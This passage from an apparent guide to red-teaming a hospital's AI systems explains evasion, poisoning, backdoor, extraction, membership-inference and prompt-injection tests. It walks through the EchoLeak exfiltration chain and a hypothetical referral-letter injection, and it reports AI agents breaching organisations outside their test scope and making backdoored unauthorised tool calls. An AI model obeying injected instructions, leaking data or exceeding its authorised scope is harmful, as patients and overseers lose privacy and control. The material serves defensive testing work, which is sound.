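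The model may also be only one layer of the system an attacker faces. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the early ones block mass attempts such as repeated queries. It also delays its response, so an attacker may not learn which attempt failed or why. The hospital's classifier offers less protection, because a contractor who sends it a scan sees the score at once.

Microsoft's experience supports much of this. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One image-reading model usually refused harmful requests typed as text, but often complied when testers placed the same instructions on a picture. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) questions whether gradient-based attacks are practical against systems that detect network intrusions. It argues that outsiders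 cannot see the gradients or query such a system, and that the features it examines constrain one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. The last point applies less to scans, because someone who can edit an image file can change almost any pixel.

There are still good reasons to test strong attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues concede they can't prove that real attackers never use gradients. If a calculated attack on a scan succeeded, the hospital would see a missed diagnosis that looked like an ordinary error, and nobody would report it to an incident database.

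An attacker may also find the same weakness without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes, keeps the best one and repeats. Gradients mainly make the search faster, so a tester who uses them can find in days what a patient attacker might find in months. A classifier that withstands a gradient attack also gives more assurance than one that has withstood only a few hand-made edits, but only against the kind of change the attack was allowed to make. For example, a classifier that resists tiny changes to every pixel may still fail when someone crops the scan.

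Surveys of practitioners help show which attacks are possible. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI between April and July 2023. All six kinds of attack they studied were possible in some real systems, but research often assumes that attackers have more access than they do in practice. Only 4.1% of respondents described a system that gave outsiders the access needed for a calculated evasion attack, while 34.6% described one that gave them enough for a query-only attack. Limits on queries tended to be strict or absent. About 16% of systems allowed fewer than 100 queries, and a similar share allowed any number. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that most published query-only attacks needed.

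These figures need some adjusting for the hospital. They describe what outsiders could reach, but the contractor and the clerk are insiders. Nearly half of respondents also built on third-party models, and if the hospital did the same, an attacker could download the original model and study it. The survey helps little with referral letters, because it left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT and predates much of today's use of agents.

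Other evidence covers practitioners' fears, which are a poor guide to what attackers do. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) notes that most research on attacks concerns evasion, whereas practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed only 12 people and found that professionals with a security education were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. This is weak evidence, but it is a modest reason to have someone with security training help write the threat model.

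The dispute affects the order in which the hospital tests attacks and how much time it gives each one. Simple attacks should come first because they take little effort and are more likely to occur. Calculated attacks are worth adding for the classifier, because the hospital already has the access they require and a missed abnormality could do serious harm.

### Filling in the coverage matrix

All four ATLAS platforms apply to the hospital product, so the planner has to filter techniques by threat model rather than by platform. For each technique, the planner asks whether any of the attackers could reach the part it targets, and whether success would lead to one of the harms. The planner also considers the model's abilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that a small language model may not understand base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, so testing it with attacks hidden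 in base64 would waste time.

The coverage matrix records the result as a status and a reason for every technique. This extract uses real techniques from MITRE's July 2026 file, but the hospital details are invented. "Tested" means the technique is in the plan.

| Technique | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0051.001 Prompt injection: Indirect | Tested | Any clinic can send the hospital a letter |
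| AML.T0051.000 Prompt injection: Direct | Tested | Clerks and doctors can type requests to a model that searches records |
| AML.T0015 Evade AI Model | Tested | A patient could gain from a false "normal" result |
| AML.T0005 Create Proxy AI Model | Tested | A contractor can send the classifier thousands of scans and train a copy |
| AML.T0010.003 AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model | Tested | The hospital built its classifier on a downloaded model |
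| AML.T0012 Valid Accounts | Left to the conventional test | Stolen passwords work here as on any other system |
| AML.T0049 Exploit Public-Facing Application | Left to the conventional test | The booking website shares a network with the classifier |
| AML.T0018.000 Poison AI Model | Left to the conventional test | An attacker would first need permission to change the model file |
| AML.T0013 Discover AI Model Ontology | Not applicable | The only labels are "normal" and "abnormal", and the manual prints both |
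| AML.T0010.005 AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Agent Tool | Not applicable | Hospital staff wrote both tools, and the model cannot add others |
| AML.T0020 Poison Training Data | Deferred to March | A proper test needs a copy of the training process, which is not ready |

The full matrix would continue through the rest of the catalogue, including the technique for sending data out through an agent's tools.

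The status doesn't always follow from the catalogue's fields. Valid Accounts has a reference to ATT&CK, which suggests a conventional test. Poison AI Model has no such reference, but a conventional tester is better placed to handle it because the hospital mainly needs to know who can overwrite a file. The planner should check that the conventional testers have accepted all three of their rows.

"Not applicable" is the easiest status to misuse, because it ends the discussion. The planner should justify it with a fact that someone can check, and note what would change the status. For example, if the hospital later connects a calendar tool from an outside company, the row on agent tools needs a new status.

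A deferred row needs a date and a person responsible. Deferral is reasonable for poisoning here, because outsiders can't reach the archive. Most of the poisoning studies that Grosse and colleagues discuss also assume that the attacker alters 10 to 30% of the training data. In an archive of 100,000 scans (an invented figure), the attacker would have to relabel at least 10,000 without anyone noticing. Some attacks need less than 3%, though, so the hospital shouldn't let the deferral become permanent.

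### Dividing 30 tester-days

Suppose the hospital can pay for 30 tester-days and has a separate budget for the conventional test. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Work | Days |
|---|---|
| Preparing the test system and checking its isolation | 3 |
| Indirect prompt injection, including misuse of the tools | 8 |
| Direct prompt injection | 4 |
| Evasion of the classifier | 6 |
| Copying the classifier through queries | 3 |
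| Checking the downloaded model | 1 |
| Attacks that combine several techniques | 2 |
| Writing the report and explaining it to developers | 3 |
| **Total** | **30** |

Indirect injection gets the most time because outsiders can attempt it, it could cause two of the worst harms, and testers have to write letters that suit this product. Of the six days on evasion, two could go to simple edits such as cropping and blurring, and four to calculated changes, which take longer to set up. The downloaded model gets one day, which is enough to check the file but not to rule out a backdoor in the model's parameters. MITRE notes that loading a model often means running code saved in its file, so testers can open the file in isolation, look for unexpected code and compare the file's cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file, with the one the publisher lists.

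The plan should probably keep the two days for combined attacks, even though they are easy to cut. In one Microsoft operation, testers used prompt injection to discover a product's internal functions, used it again to generate a script that called those functions, and then ran the script to extract private user data. A team that tested each technique separately might have rated every step as minor.

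The hospital should also set its acceptance criteria, the results that will count as a pass, before the first attack.

### Choosing testers and agreeing the rules

This plan calls for independent testers with experience of image classifiers, language models and ordinary networks. Their training will affect what they look for. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), practitioners with a background in language processing tended to see red teaming as a form of classification, a familiar task in their field. Such a tester might label thousands of replies and never try the messaging tool. The team also needs a doctor who can judge whether a missing sentence in a summary would change a patient's treatment.

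The rules of engagement set out what the testers may do. They begin with written authorisation, because an attack without permission may be a crime even if the attacker means well. Someone with authority over the systems should sign the authorisation, which should name the testers, the dates, the systems in scope and any prohibited methods.

The hospital can't authorise attacks on a system it doesn't own, so it also needs the language-model supplier's written permission. Without it, the supplier might treat the test as abuse and suspend the account that doctors depend on. ETSI requires operators to test before deployment with support from developers, which gives the hospital a basis for requesting permission. The hospital should also ask how many queries it may send, how long the supplier keeps them, and whether the model version will stay fixed during the test.

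Testers should work on a copy of the live system with the same model versions, settings, filters and permissions. The plan should record any differences, since they could change the results. The copy should contain invented patient records, because real ones would create a privacy risk every time a tester sent a letter to the supplier's model. Its messaging tool should deliver only to test mailboxes. Membership inference is an exception because it requires real training records. ETSI allows private training data only in the training and development environments, so testers should run that test there and report totals instead of names.

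The rules should also say when to stop and whom to call. For the hospital, testers should stop if:

- a real patient's details appear in an output;
- a message or connection leaves the test system by an unapproved route;
- a live clinical service slows down or fails;
- they find signs that a real attacker is already inside;
- the hospital or the supplier asks them to stop.

Stop conditions written for people are not enough when an AI agent carries out the attacks, because the agent can act faster than anyone can read its logs. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured security evaluations. An instruction to stay within scope is therefore not a safe way to contain an automated tester.

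The network has to enforce the boundary. The hospital should block all outgoing connections by default and allow only the route to the language-model supplier, through a gateway that records the traffic. The agent should have its own temporary passwords, none of which work on live systems. Before the test, someone should check the block by trying to connect from the test system to an outside address that the hospital controls. Someone outside the test system also needs a way to cut the agent's connection at once, and should try it before the agent starts.

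## Testing for evasion, poisoning and theft

The classifier is a good place to start testing because the testers have full access to it. They can attack it through its inputs (evasion), its training data (poisoning) and its answers (model extraction and membership inference). The classifier can pass any of these tests just because the attack was too weak, so the testers need to know how to recognize a misleading pass.

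### Evasion: searching for a harmful change

An evasion test starts with scans that the classifier gets right. For each one, the testers search for a small change that raises the model's loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct label. If the classifier gives an abnormal scan a 90% probability of being abnormal, the usual loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If a change cuts that probability to 20%, the loss rises to −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, and the classifier passes the scan as normal. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the search as:

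maximise L(x + δ, y) over every δ in S

Here L is the loss, x is the scan, y is its correct label, δ is the change, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make.

The testers have to define S before they start. A common choice lets each pixel's value change by up to a fixed amount, ε. If black is 0 and white is 1, an ε of 0.03 allows a change of 3% of the full range. The doctor on the test team should look at some altered scans, because if a change hides the abnormality from a radiologist too, "normal" becomes a reasonable answer. S should also match the threat model. Edits such as cropping or pasting over a region fall outside a limit on small pixel changes and need separate tests.

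Projected gradient descent is the standard way to run the search when the testers have the model's parameters:

1. Start at a random point within the allowed range around the scan.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel.
3. Move every pixel by a small step, α, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any pixel that has left the allowed range back to its edge. This is the "projection".
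5. Repeat until the loss stops rising, then restart from other random points and keep the most harmful result.

Each round computes xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))), where ∇L is the gradient and Π is the projection. Suppose a pixel's original value is 0.500 and α is 0.01. If ε is 0.03, the pixel may move between 0.470 and 0.530. If it starts at 0.515 and its gradient is positive in both rounds, the first step raises it to 0.525. The second would raise it to 0.535, so the projection returns it to 0.530.

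Restarting the search from different points helps show whether it has missed a more damaging input. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would do little better. Their evidence comes from small pictures of digits and everyday objects, so the testers should check whether restarts also reach similar losses on chest scans.

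An attacker who can only query the classifier has no gradient to follow. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) needs only the score for each label. The attack begins by covering the image with thin vertical stripes, each lightened or darkened by ε. In each round, it picks a square at a random position, pushes the square's pixels to one edge of the allowed range and queries the classifier. It keeps the change only if the correct label's score falls relative to that of the highest-scoring wrong label.

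The squares shrink as the search goes on. On a scan 1,000 pixels wide, if the first square covered 5% of the image (an illustrative setting), the side length would shrink from 224 pixels to 14 over 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the attack was 1.8 to 3 times as query-efficient as the best recent attack of its kind. It also sometimes beat gradient-based attacks, so it is worth running even when testers have full access to the model.

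The main result is the attack success rate. Suppose the testers use 200 abnormal scans and the classifier flags 180 of them before any attack. If the attack makes the classifier pass 45 of those 180 as normal, the success rate is 25%, and the classifier still flags 135 of the 200, or 67.5%. The 20 scans it missed before the attack are ordinary errors and don't count toward the success rate.

As a control, the testers should also add random noise of the same size. If noise alone changes the classification of many scans, the classifier is fragile even without an attacker. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, distinguish deliberate attacks from ordinary changes in the data, such as those caused by a new X-ray machine. The hospital needs to know about both problems, which may need different fixes.

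### Signs of a misleading pass

A gradient-based attack can fail because the classifier is robust, or because something has made the gradient useless. Suppose the hospital's software rounds every pixel to one of 16 grey levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. Almost no attacks would succeed in the test, although harmful changes may still exist.

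*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls this effect obfuscated gradients and lists results that should make a tester suspicious.

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One large step works better than many small ones | The longer search is probably getting stuck |
| A query-only attack beats one with full access | Full access includes everything a query-only attacker has |
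| Success stays below 100% however large the change | An attacker who may replace the whole image should always win |
| Random sampling finds harmful changes that the gradient search misses | The gradient is pointing the wrong way |
| A larger ε does not raise the success rate | The larger set contains every change in the smaller one |

These checks take little effort, and the testers should include them in the report. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case, so passing every check doesn't prove that the test was sound.

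Testers can often work around the cause. If it is rounding, they run the software normally to get the output but leave out the rounding when they compute the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step but still useful over many steps. If the software shifts or resizes each scan at random, they average the gradient over many random draws.

### Why a defence must face adaptive attacks

Athalye and colleagues developed these methods while re-examining nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partially, while staying within the limits that each defence's paper set on changes to the input. Several defended classifiers fell to 0% accuracy.

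The defence by Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training, withstood testing by Athalye and colleagues. It trains a model on correctly labelled attack examples. Mądry and colleagues had reported 46% accuracy under attack on one set of small photographs, and Athalye and colleagues measured 47%. That is better than most rival defences, but a hospital would be unlikely to accept a classifier that failed on half of its altered scans.

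After this, nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences to see whether these tests were good enough. They got past all 13 using only well-known tools.

The original tests of the 13 defences often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Some also used a loss that was a poor measure of whether an attack succeeded, so even minimising it perfectly might not have produced a successful attack. The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones they replaced. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single attack would have beaten all 13 defences, and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

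*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim about automation by giving language-model agents the papers and code for 51 implementations of real defences, along with 24 simplified versions written for teaching. The best agent on the real implementations broke 21% of them. Another agent broke 75% of the teaching versions but only 13% of the real ones, so success on the teaching versions was a poor guide to success on real code. Models have improved a great deal since these results were published in March 2025, so 21% is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of what an attacker could automate now.

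Defences lag behind attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds no defence that combines practical robustness, mathematical guarantees and the ability to scale. Adversarial training works poorly against kinds of change that were not used in training. Methods with guarantees usually cover only changes too small for a person to notice.

If a supplier tells the hospital that its classifier has a defence against altered scans, the testers should therefore ask who attacked that defence, how much the attackers knew about it and how long they spent. The testers should then spend some of the four days planned for calculated changes attacking it themselves. The same applies to defences against prompt injection.

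### Poisoning: planting marked records

In a poisoning test, the testers act as an attacker with access to the archive. They add altered records to the training data in a copy of the training pipeline, then train a new model. They keep a separate list of the planted records so that they can count how many got through and delete them all afterwards. The hospital has postponed this test until March.

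The test measures two things. One is detection, or how many planted records the hospital's own checks catch before training. The other is effect, or what the surviving records do to the model. For a backdoor, the testers might put a small mark in the corner of some abnormal scans, label them "normal", and then measure:

- how often the trained model passes new abnormal scans that carry the mark;
- how well it classifies scans without the mark;
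- how it treats scans with a similar mark, which shows how precisely it has learned the trigger.

Testers also need a model trained the same way but without the planted records. If that model also passes marked scans, the mark is probably hiding something in the image, and there may be no backdoor.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) challenged the idea that attackers must poison a given share of the training data, which would make large training sets safer. Researchers have usually measured poisoning as a share, like the 10 to 30% mentioned earlier. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models are normally trained on more text, so the largest saw over 20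 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the finished model produced gibberish after the trigger. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Similarly, in fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

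The study is limited because gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach and the largest model was small by current standards. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

Two studies address some of these gaps. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned agents to make an unauthorised tool call when a trigger appeared. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to train the models as agents. The last row of the table gives their results for one 4-billion-parameter model and a rare trigger phrase.

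| Study | Behaviour | Result by number of poisoned records |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 100 failed, 250 worked |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | An unauthorised tool call | Fewer than 750 failed, and success became common from about 1,000 |
| Hu and colleagues | An attacker's command, after further clean training | 2,500 worked on 1.4% of requests, about 500,000 on 20% |

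Backdoors can therefore survive clean training, but the number of records needed depends heavily on the behaviour and the trigger. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, it activated the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest models at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests.

None of these experiments used an image classifier. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a hypothetical case in which an insider adds about 250 poisoned images to a million-image radiology archive and causes years of missed cancers. The hospital shouldn't assume that 250 scans would be enough, or that an attacker would need 10% of the archive. It can test how many poisoned scans an attack needs by planting, say, 0, 100, 250 and 1,000 of them and training three models at each level, for 12 training runs in total.

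Repeating each level is important because the result of a single run can be misleading. In one of Pallakonda and colleagues' settings, four runs differed only in their random starting conditions and finished with almost the same training loss, yet the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A tester who had done only the weakest run might have concluded that the attack didn't work.

Good performance on ordinary inputs doesn't rule out poisoning either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after the first stage of training, against 58.3% for a clean one. Detection rates can also mislead, because a check that catches 90% of planted scans still leaves 500 in the archive if the attacker plants 5,000. The report should give the number missed as well as the percentage caught, and describe how obvious the planted scans were.

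Even a well-run test covers only the triggers that the testers planted, so it can show how vulnerable the pipeline is but not that the model already in use is clean. The hospital can't run such a test on the rented language model, because the supplier controls its training, but it can monitor what the model does. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. The version they recommend caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. But all the malicious calls were the same command, so the result doesn't show how the monitor would handle a variety of attacks.

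### Model extraction: what a query budget buys

To test for model extraction, the testers act as the contractor and train a copy of the classifier on its outputs. They repeat this with several query budgets, because almost any model can be copied with unlimited queries. The copy should start from the same downloaded model the hospital used, since an attacker might be able to identify it. MITRE notes that attackers search technical papers and blogs for details of a victim's models that help them build more realistic copies.

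Agreement between the copy and the original can be a misleading measure when most scans are normal. In this invented example, the original flags 10% of the test scans as abnormal. The last column gives the share of evasion attacks developed on the copy that also work on the original.

| Queries | Agreement on all scans | Agreement on scans the original flags | Attacks that carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
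| 0 (trained on public labels only) | 88% | 35% | 10% |
| 100 | 90% | 41% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 68% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 87% | 55% |

A program that answered "normal" every time would agree with the original on 90% of scans, so high agreement in the first column is weak evidence of a good copy. The second column shows that the copy becomes useful somewhere between 100 and 10,000 queries. The row for zero queries shows how much an attacker could achieve without the hospital's answers, so only the improvement over that row counts as theft.

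The last column is the most important for patients, because an attacker with a copy of the model can prepare altered scans offline, where the hospital's logs won't record it. MITRE notes that this preparation is difficult to prevent.

The testers should convert the query budget into time. If the hospital limits each account to 200 scans a day, 10,000 queries take 50 days, or five days with ten accounts. A test that stops at one account's daily limit would pass a product that a patient attacker could easily defeat. Unsuitable query images can also produce a false pass, so the testers should use chest scans like those a contractor would have.

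### Membership inference: looking for the few

A membership-inference test needs two groups of scans, one from the training data (members) and one that the classifier has never seen (non-members). The attack scores how likely each scan is to be a member, and the testers compare the scores with the scans' actual membership. The two groups must otherwise be alike, because if the members came from an old X-ray machine and the non-members from a new one, the attack might learn to tell the machines apart instead of detecting membership.

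Many reports give the attack's average accuracy, where 50% is no better than chance, but an average can hide a serious leak. Suppose the hospital tests two attacks on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members (all figures invented). Attack A confidently labels 110 people as members, is right about 100 of them, and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B does slightly better than chance on everyone but never identifies anyone with high confidence.

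| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 50.2% | 55% |
| Members found when 10 non-members are wrongly named | 100 | 12 |
| True-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 1% | 0.12% |
| Share of those named who are members | 91% | 55% |

An attacker using attack A can name 100 patients and be right about nine times in ten, while attack B gives little reason for confidence about any individual, even though A looks harmless and B looks more dangerous by average accuracy. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly names. Fixing the false-positive rate at a very low value, such as 0.1%, focuses the test on the patients whom an attacker could identify with confidence. These patients often have unusual scans, because a model is more likely to memorise an example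 that resembles few others.

The measure requires many non-members. With only 1,000, a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows one mistake, so a single unusual scan could change the result. The testers should also consider whom a real attacker would check. If only 1% of 100,000 people were in the training data, attack A would correctly name 10 of the 1,000 members and wrongly name 99 others, so fewer than one in ten of the people it named would be members. An attacker who already suspects that a particular patient took part in a study could rely much more on a positive result.

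When a product passes a test it should have failed, the cause is usually a weak attack. The simple method described earlier compares every scan's loss with one threshold, but some scans are difficult for any model. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and an unusual scan has a loss of 0.4. The simple attack classifies the scan as absent from the training data. A stronger attack trains some comparison models with that scan and others without it. If the loss is typically about 2.0 without the scan and 0.4 with it, the scan was almost certainly in the training data.

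Privacy defences need adaptive tests too. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines model-inversion defences that researchers had tested with fixed attacks, and finds that simple changes to the attacks recovered substantially more private information. It also finds a trade-off between privacy and robustness to evasion, so if the hospital uses adversarial training to protect its classifier against altered scans, it should rerun the privacy tests.

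### Tools and what they leave to the tester

Open-source tools can do much of the routine work. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library that began at IBM, covers all the attack families in this section. It includes projected gradient descent, Square Attack, several ways of planting and detecting poisoned data, model extraction and membership inference. Privacy Meter, from the National University of Singapore, specialises in membership inference and can train the comparison models. Before choosing a tool, testers should check when its developers last released a version and whether it works with the hospital's software.

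AutoAttack tests for evasion by running four attacks with fixed settings, which make it harder for a developer to choose a weak attack by accident or on purpose. Three of the attacks use gradients, and the fourth is Square Attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models.

They also limit what the tool can establish. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a 2019 checklist for sound evaluations, which includes using a variety of attacks, checking that each search has finished, and using adaptive attacks. AutoAttack provides the first two, but it can't design an attack for a new defence. It also needs adjusting for the hospital's classifier, which has two labels, because one of its gradient attacks uses a loss defined only for models with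 at least four.

Testers can easily connect a tool to the wrong part of the product. If they leave out the software that resizes each scan, for example, the tool will still run and print a success rate, but they may miss a weakness in the resizing. The testers still have to decide which changes to allow, how many queries an attacker could make and which patients would be most exposed. They should try each tool on an undefended model first, since an attack that fails there is probably set up wrongly.

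## Testing for prompt injection in assistants and agents

The hospital's language model must be tested differently from its classifier. Testers can only send it queries, and attackers write to it in ordinary language, so nobody can define a small set of allowed changes and search through them. A successful injection can also do more than produce a wrong answer, because the model can search records and send messages.

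### Why the weakness exists

Before the model drafts a summary, the hospital's software joins the developer's instructions, the doctor's request, the scan result and any retrieved letters into a single prompt. The model receives this prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. A line marking where a letter starts is also just tokens. It may make the model less likely to follow instructions in the letter, but nothing in the model enforces the boundary.

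David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (NCSC, December 2025) that NIST's comparison with SQL injection explains the attack well but can mislead people about how to fix it. A developer can send a database the command and the user's data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no such separation. Developers can train a model to prioritize their instructions, but this produces only a tendency, and attackers can look for ways around it.

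David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Testers may find this description more useful because it draws their attention to what the model is allowed to do. For the hospital, the worst case is roughly what an attacker could do with direct access to the record search and the messaging tool.

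### From a referral letter to an outgoing message

Suppose an attacker has taken over a small clinic's mailbox and wants patient records to sell. The attacker sends the hospital a referral letter containing hidden instructions for the hospital's AI assistant to collect patients' notes and send them to the clinic. Days later, a doctor asks the assistant for a summary.

| Step | Control that could stop the attack | How the control can fail |
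|---|---|---|
| The letter enters the record system | Remove any text that a person could not see on the page | Visible, ordinary-looking sentences can also carry instructions |
| The software adds the letter to the prompt | Run a detector that looks for injected instructions | The attacker rewords the text until the detector passes it |
| The model acts on the hidden text | Train the model to treat letters only as material to summarise | Training makes this less likely, but not impossible |
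| The model searches for other patients' notes | Limit the search to the patient whose summary is open | That patient's own notes are still within reach |
| The model asks the messaging tool to send the notes | Require the doctor's approval | A busy doctor approves without reading |
| The message leaves the hospital | Allow only a short list of addresses | The clinic is on the list |

An attack written in ordinary language can still succeed after the letter has been cleaned, the detector run and the model trained. The limits on searching and sending are conventional software, so they apply even when the model fully follows the attacker's instructions, but they have to be narrow. Running the search with the user's permissions would stop a clerk from reading forbidden records, but it would do little here, because the user is a doctor who may be entitled to open thousands of records.

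### EchoLeak, a flaw in a deployed product

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw recorded as CVE-2025-32711, followed much the same path as the referral letter. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past one safeguard after another:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The message reads like a business request to a person, so Microsoft's injection detector lets it through.
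2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files.
3. Copilot follows the email's instructions and puts confidential data into the address of a link. A filter normally removes outside links, but it doesn't recognise this link's format.
4. The link points to an image, so the employee's software tries to load it without waiting for a click.
5. The software blocks images from unapproved sites, but the request goes through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which passes it to the attacker's server.

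Researchers at Aim Security built a working version of the attack and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies published details on 11 June, and Microsoft reported no known use of the flaw against customers.

EchoLeak's main advance over an earlier attack on the same product was that the user no longer had to click a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the earlier attack, which also began with an email and ended with inbox data in a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system, which is true only in a limited sense because the known attackers were researchers and a similar flaw had already been found.

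Microsoft rated the severity of EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). A hospital that repairs flaws in order of score could therefore give EchoLeak a different priority depending on which source it uses.

The repair closed this route but did not remove the model's tendency to follow instructions in an email. In August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* mentioned another attack on Copilot, in which a secret input made the assistant leak a password. A hospital that buys a repaired assistant still has to test the other ways data could leave.

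### Running the test

The test has to cover the connected systems as well as the model's replies. For the hospital, it could run as follows:

1. List every input that an attacker could influence, including letters, notes from other clinics, text fields inside scan files and typed requests. Results from the record search belong on the list too, because an old letter in the hospital's own system is still an outsider's text.
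2. List what each tool can do, including which records it can open, which addresses it can reach and what it can change.
3. Describe each harmful outcome as an event that someone can observe. "A privacy breach" is too vague. "Text from patient B's record reaches a mailbox while the assistant is summarising patient A" is specific enough.
4. Run harmless letters first, to see how often the assistant completes the task and how often it fails without an attack.
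5. Run stored attacks from public collections and earlier tests, rewritten as referral letters.
6. Run adaptive attacks, with testers who know the hospital's instructions, detector and tool limits.
7. After each attempt, check the connected systems and return them to their starting state.

To make leaks easy to find, the testers can put a unique invented phrase in each test record and search for it in the test mailboxes and the gateway's logs. They should also read any unexpected message, because a model can translate or encode the phrase.

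The model's own account of what it did is poor evidence. Its output may describe sending a message that the tool blocked, or may be a normal summary even though a message was sent. In EchoLeak, the email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen little more than a broken image.

The hospital's logs can also miss an attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes Shadowleak, an attack on a ChatGPT research agent connected to Gmail. The agent sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and company network might have shown no sign of the theft. If the hospital's supplier offers web browsing on its own servers, the hospital should turn browsing off or obtain the supplier's logs for the test.

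The testers should record separately what the model tried to do and what happened. Suppose that in 200 attempts (invented figures) the model tries to send a forbidden message 30 times, and the messaging tool blocks 29 of them. The model failed in 15% of attempts and the product in 0.5%. The first figure shows how much the hospital depends on a single control in the messaging tool.

A finding missing from a summary is harder to detect than an unexpected message. Each test record should therefore contain known findings, so that a tester can check the summary against a list. The doctor on the team can judge whether an ambiguous sentence would mislead a colleague. A second language model can judge the summaries more quickly, but attacks can fool it too.

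A defence can also stop attacks by making the assistant useless. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with PromptGuard, a detector that discards any document it flags. Under one attack, the agent it protected completed the user's real task only 16% of the time. That failure might be enough for an attacker who wants the hospital to overlook a referral.

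The test can also check the hospital's monitoring. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack over several tries, so failed tool calls can be an early warning. If testers cause dozens of refused searches in an afternoon and nobody at the hospital notices, they should include that in their report.

### How far stored attacks go

Testers can save work by starting with public collections of attacks, and one of the largest came from a competition. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the competition, in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 language models between 8 March and 6 April 2025. The security company Gray Swan ran it with the UK AI Security Institute and offered $171,800 in prizes. In each of the 44 scenarios, the agent had a job, rules and simulated tools, and participants tried to make it produce a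 specified harmful result. AI judges scored the attempts, and human experts could review appeals.

One agent acted as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records. Its instructions were never to look up anyone except the current user, but it chose which patient number to give the tool, so the other 99 patients' privacy depended on the model following its instructions. The hospital would make the same mistake if it relied on the prompt to restrict the record search.

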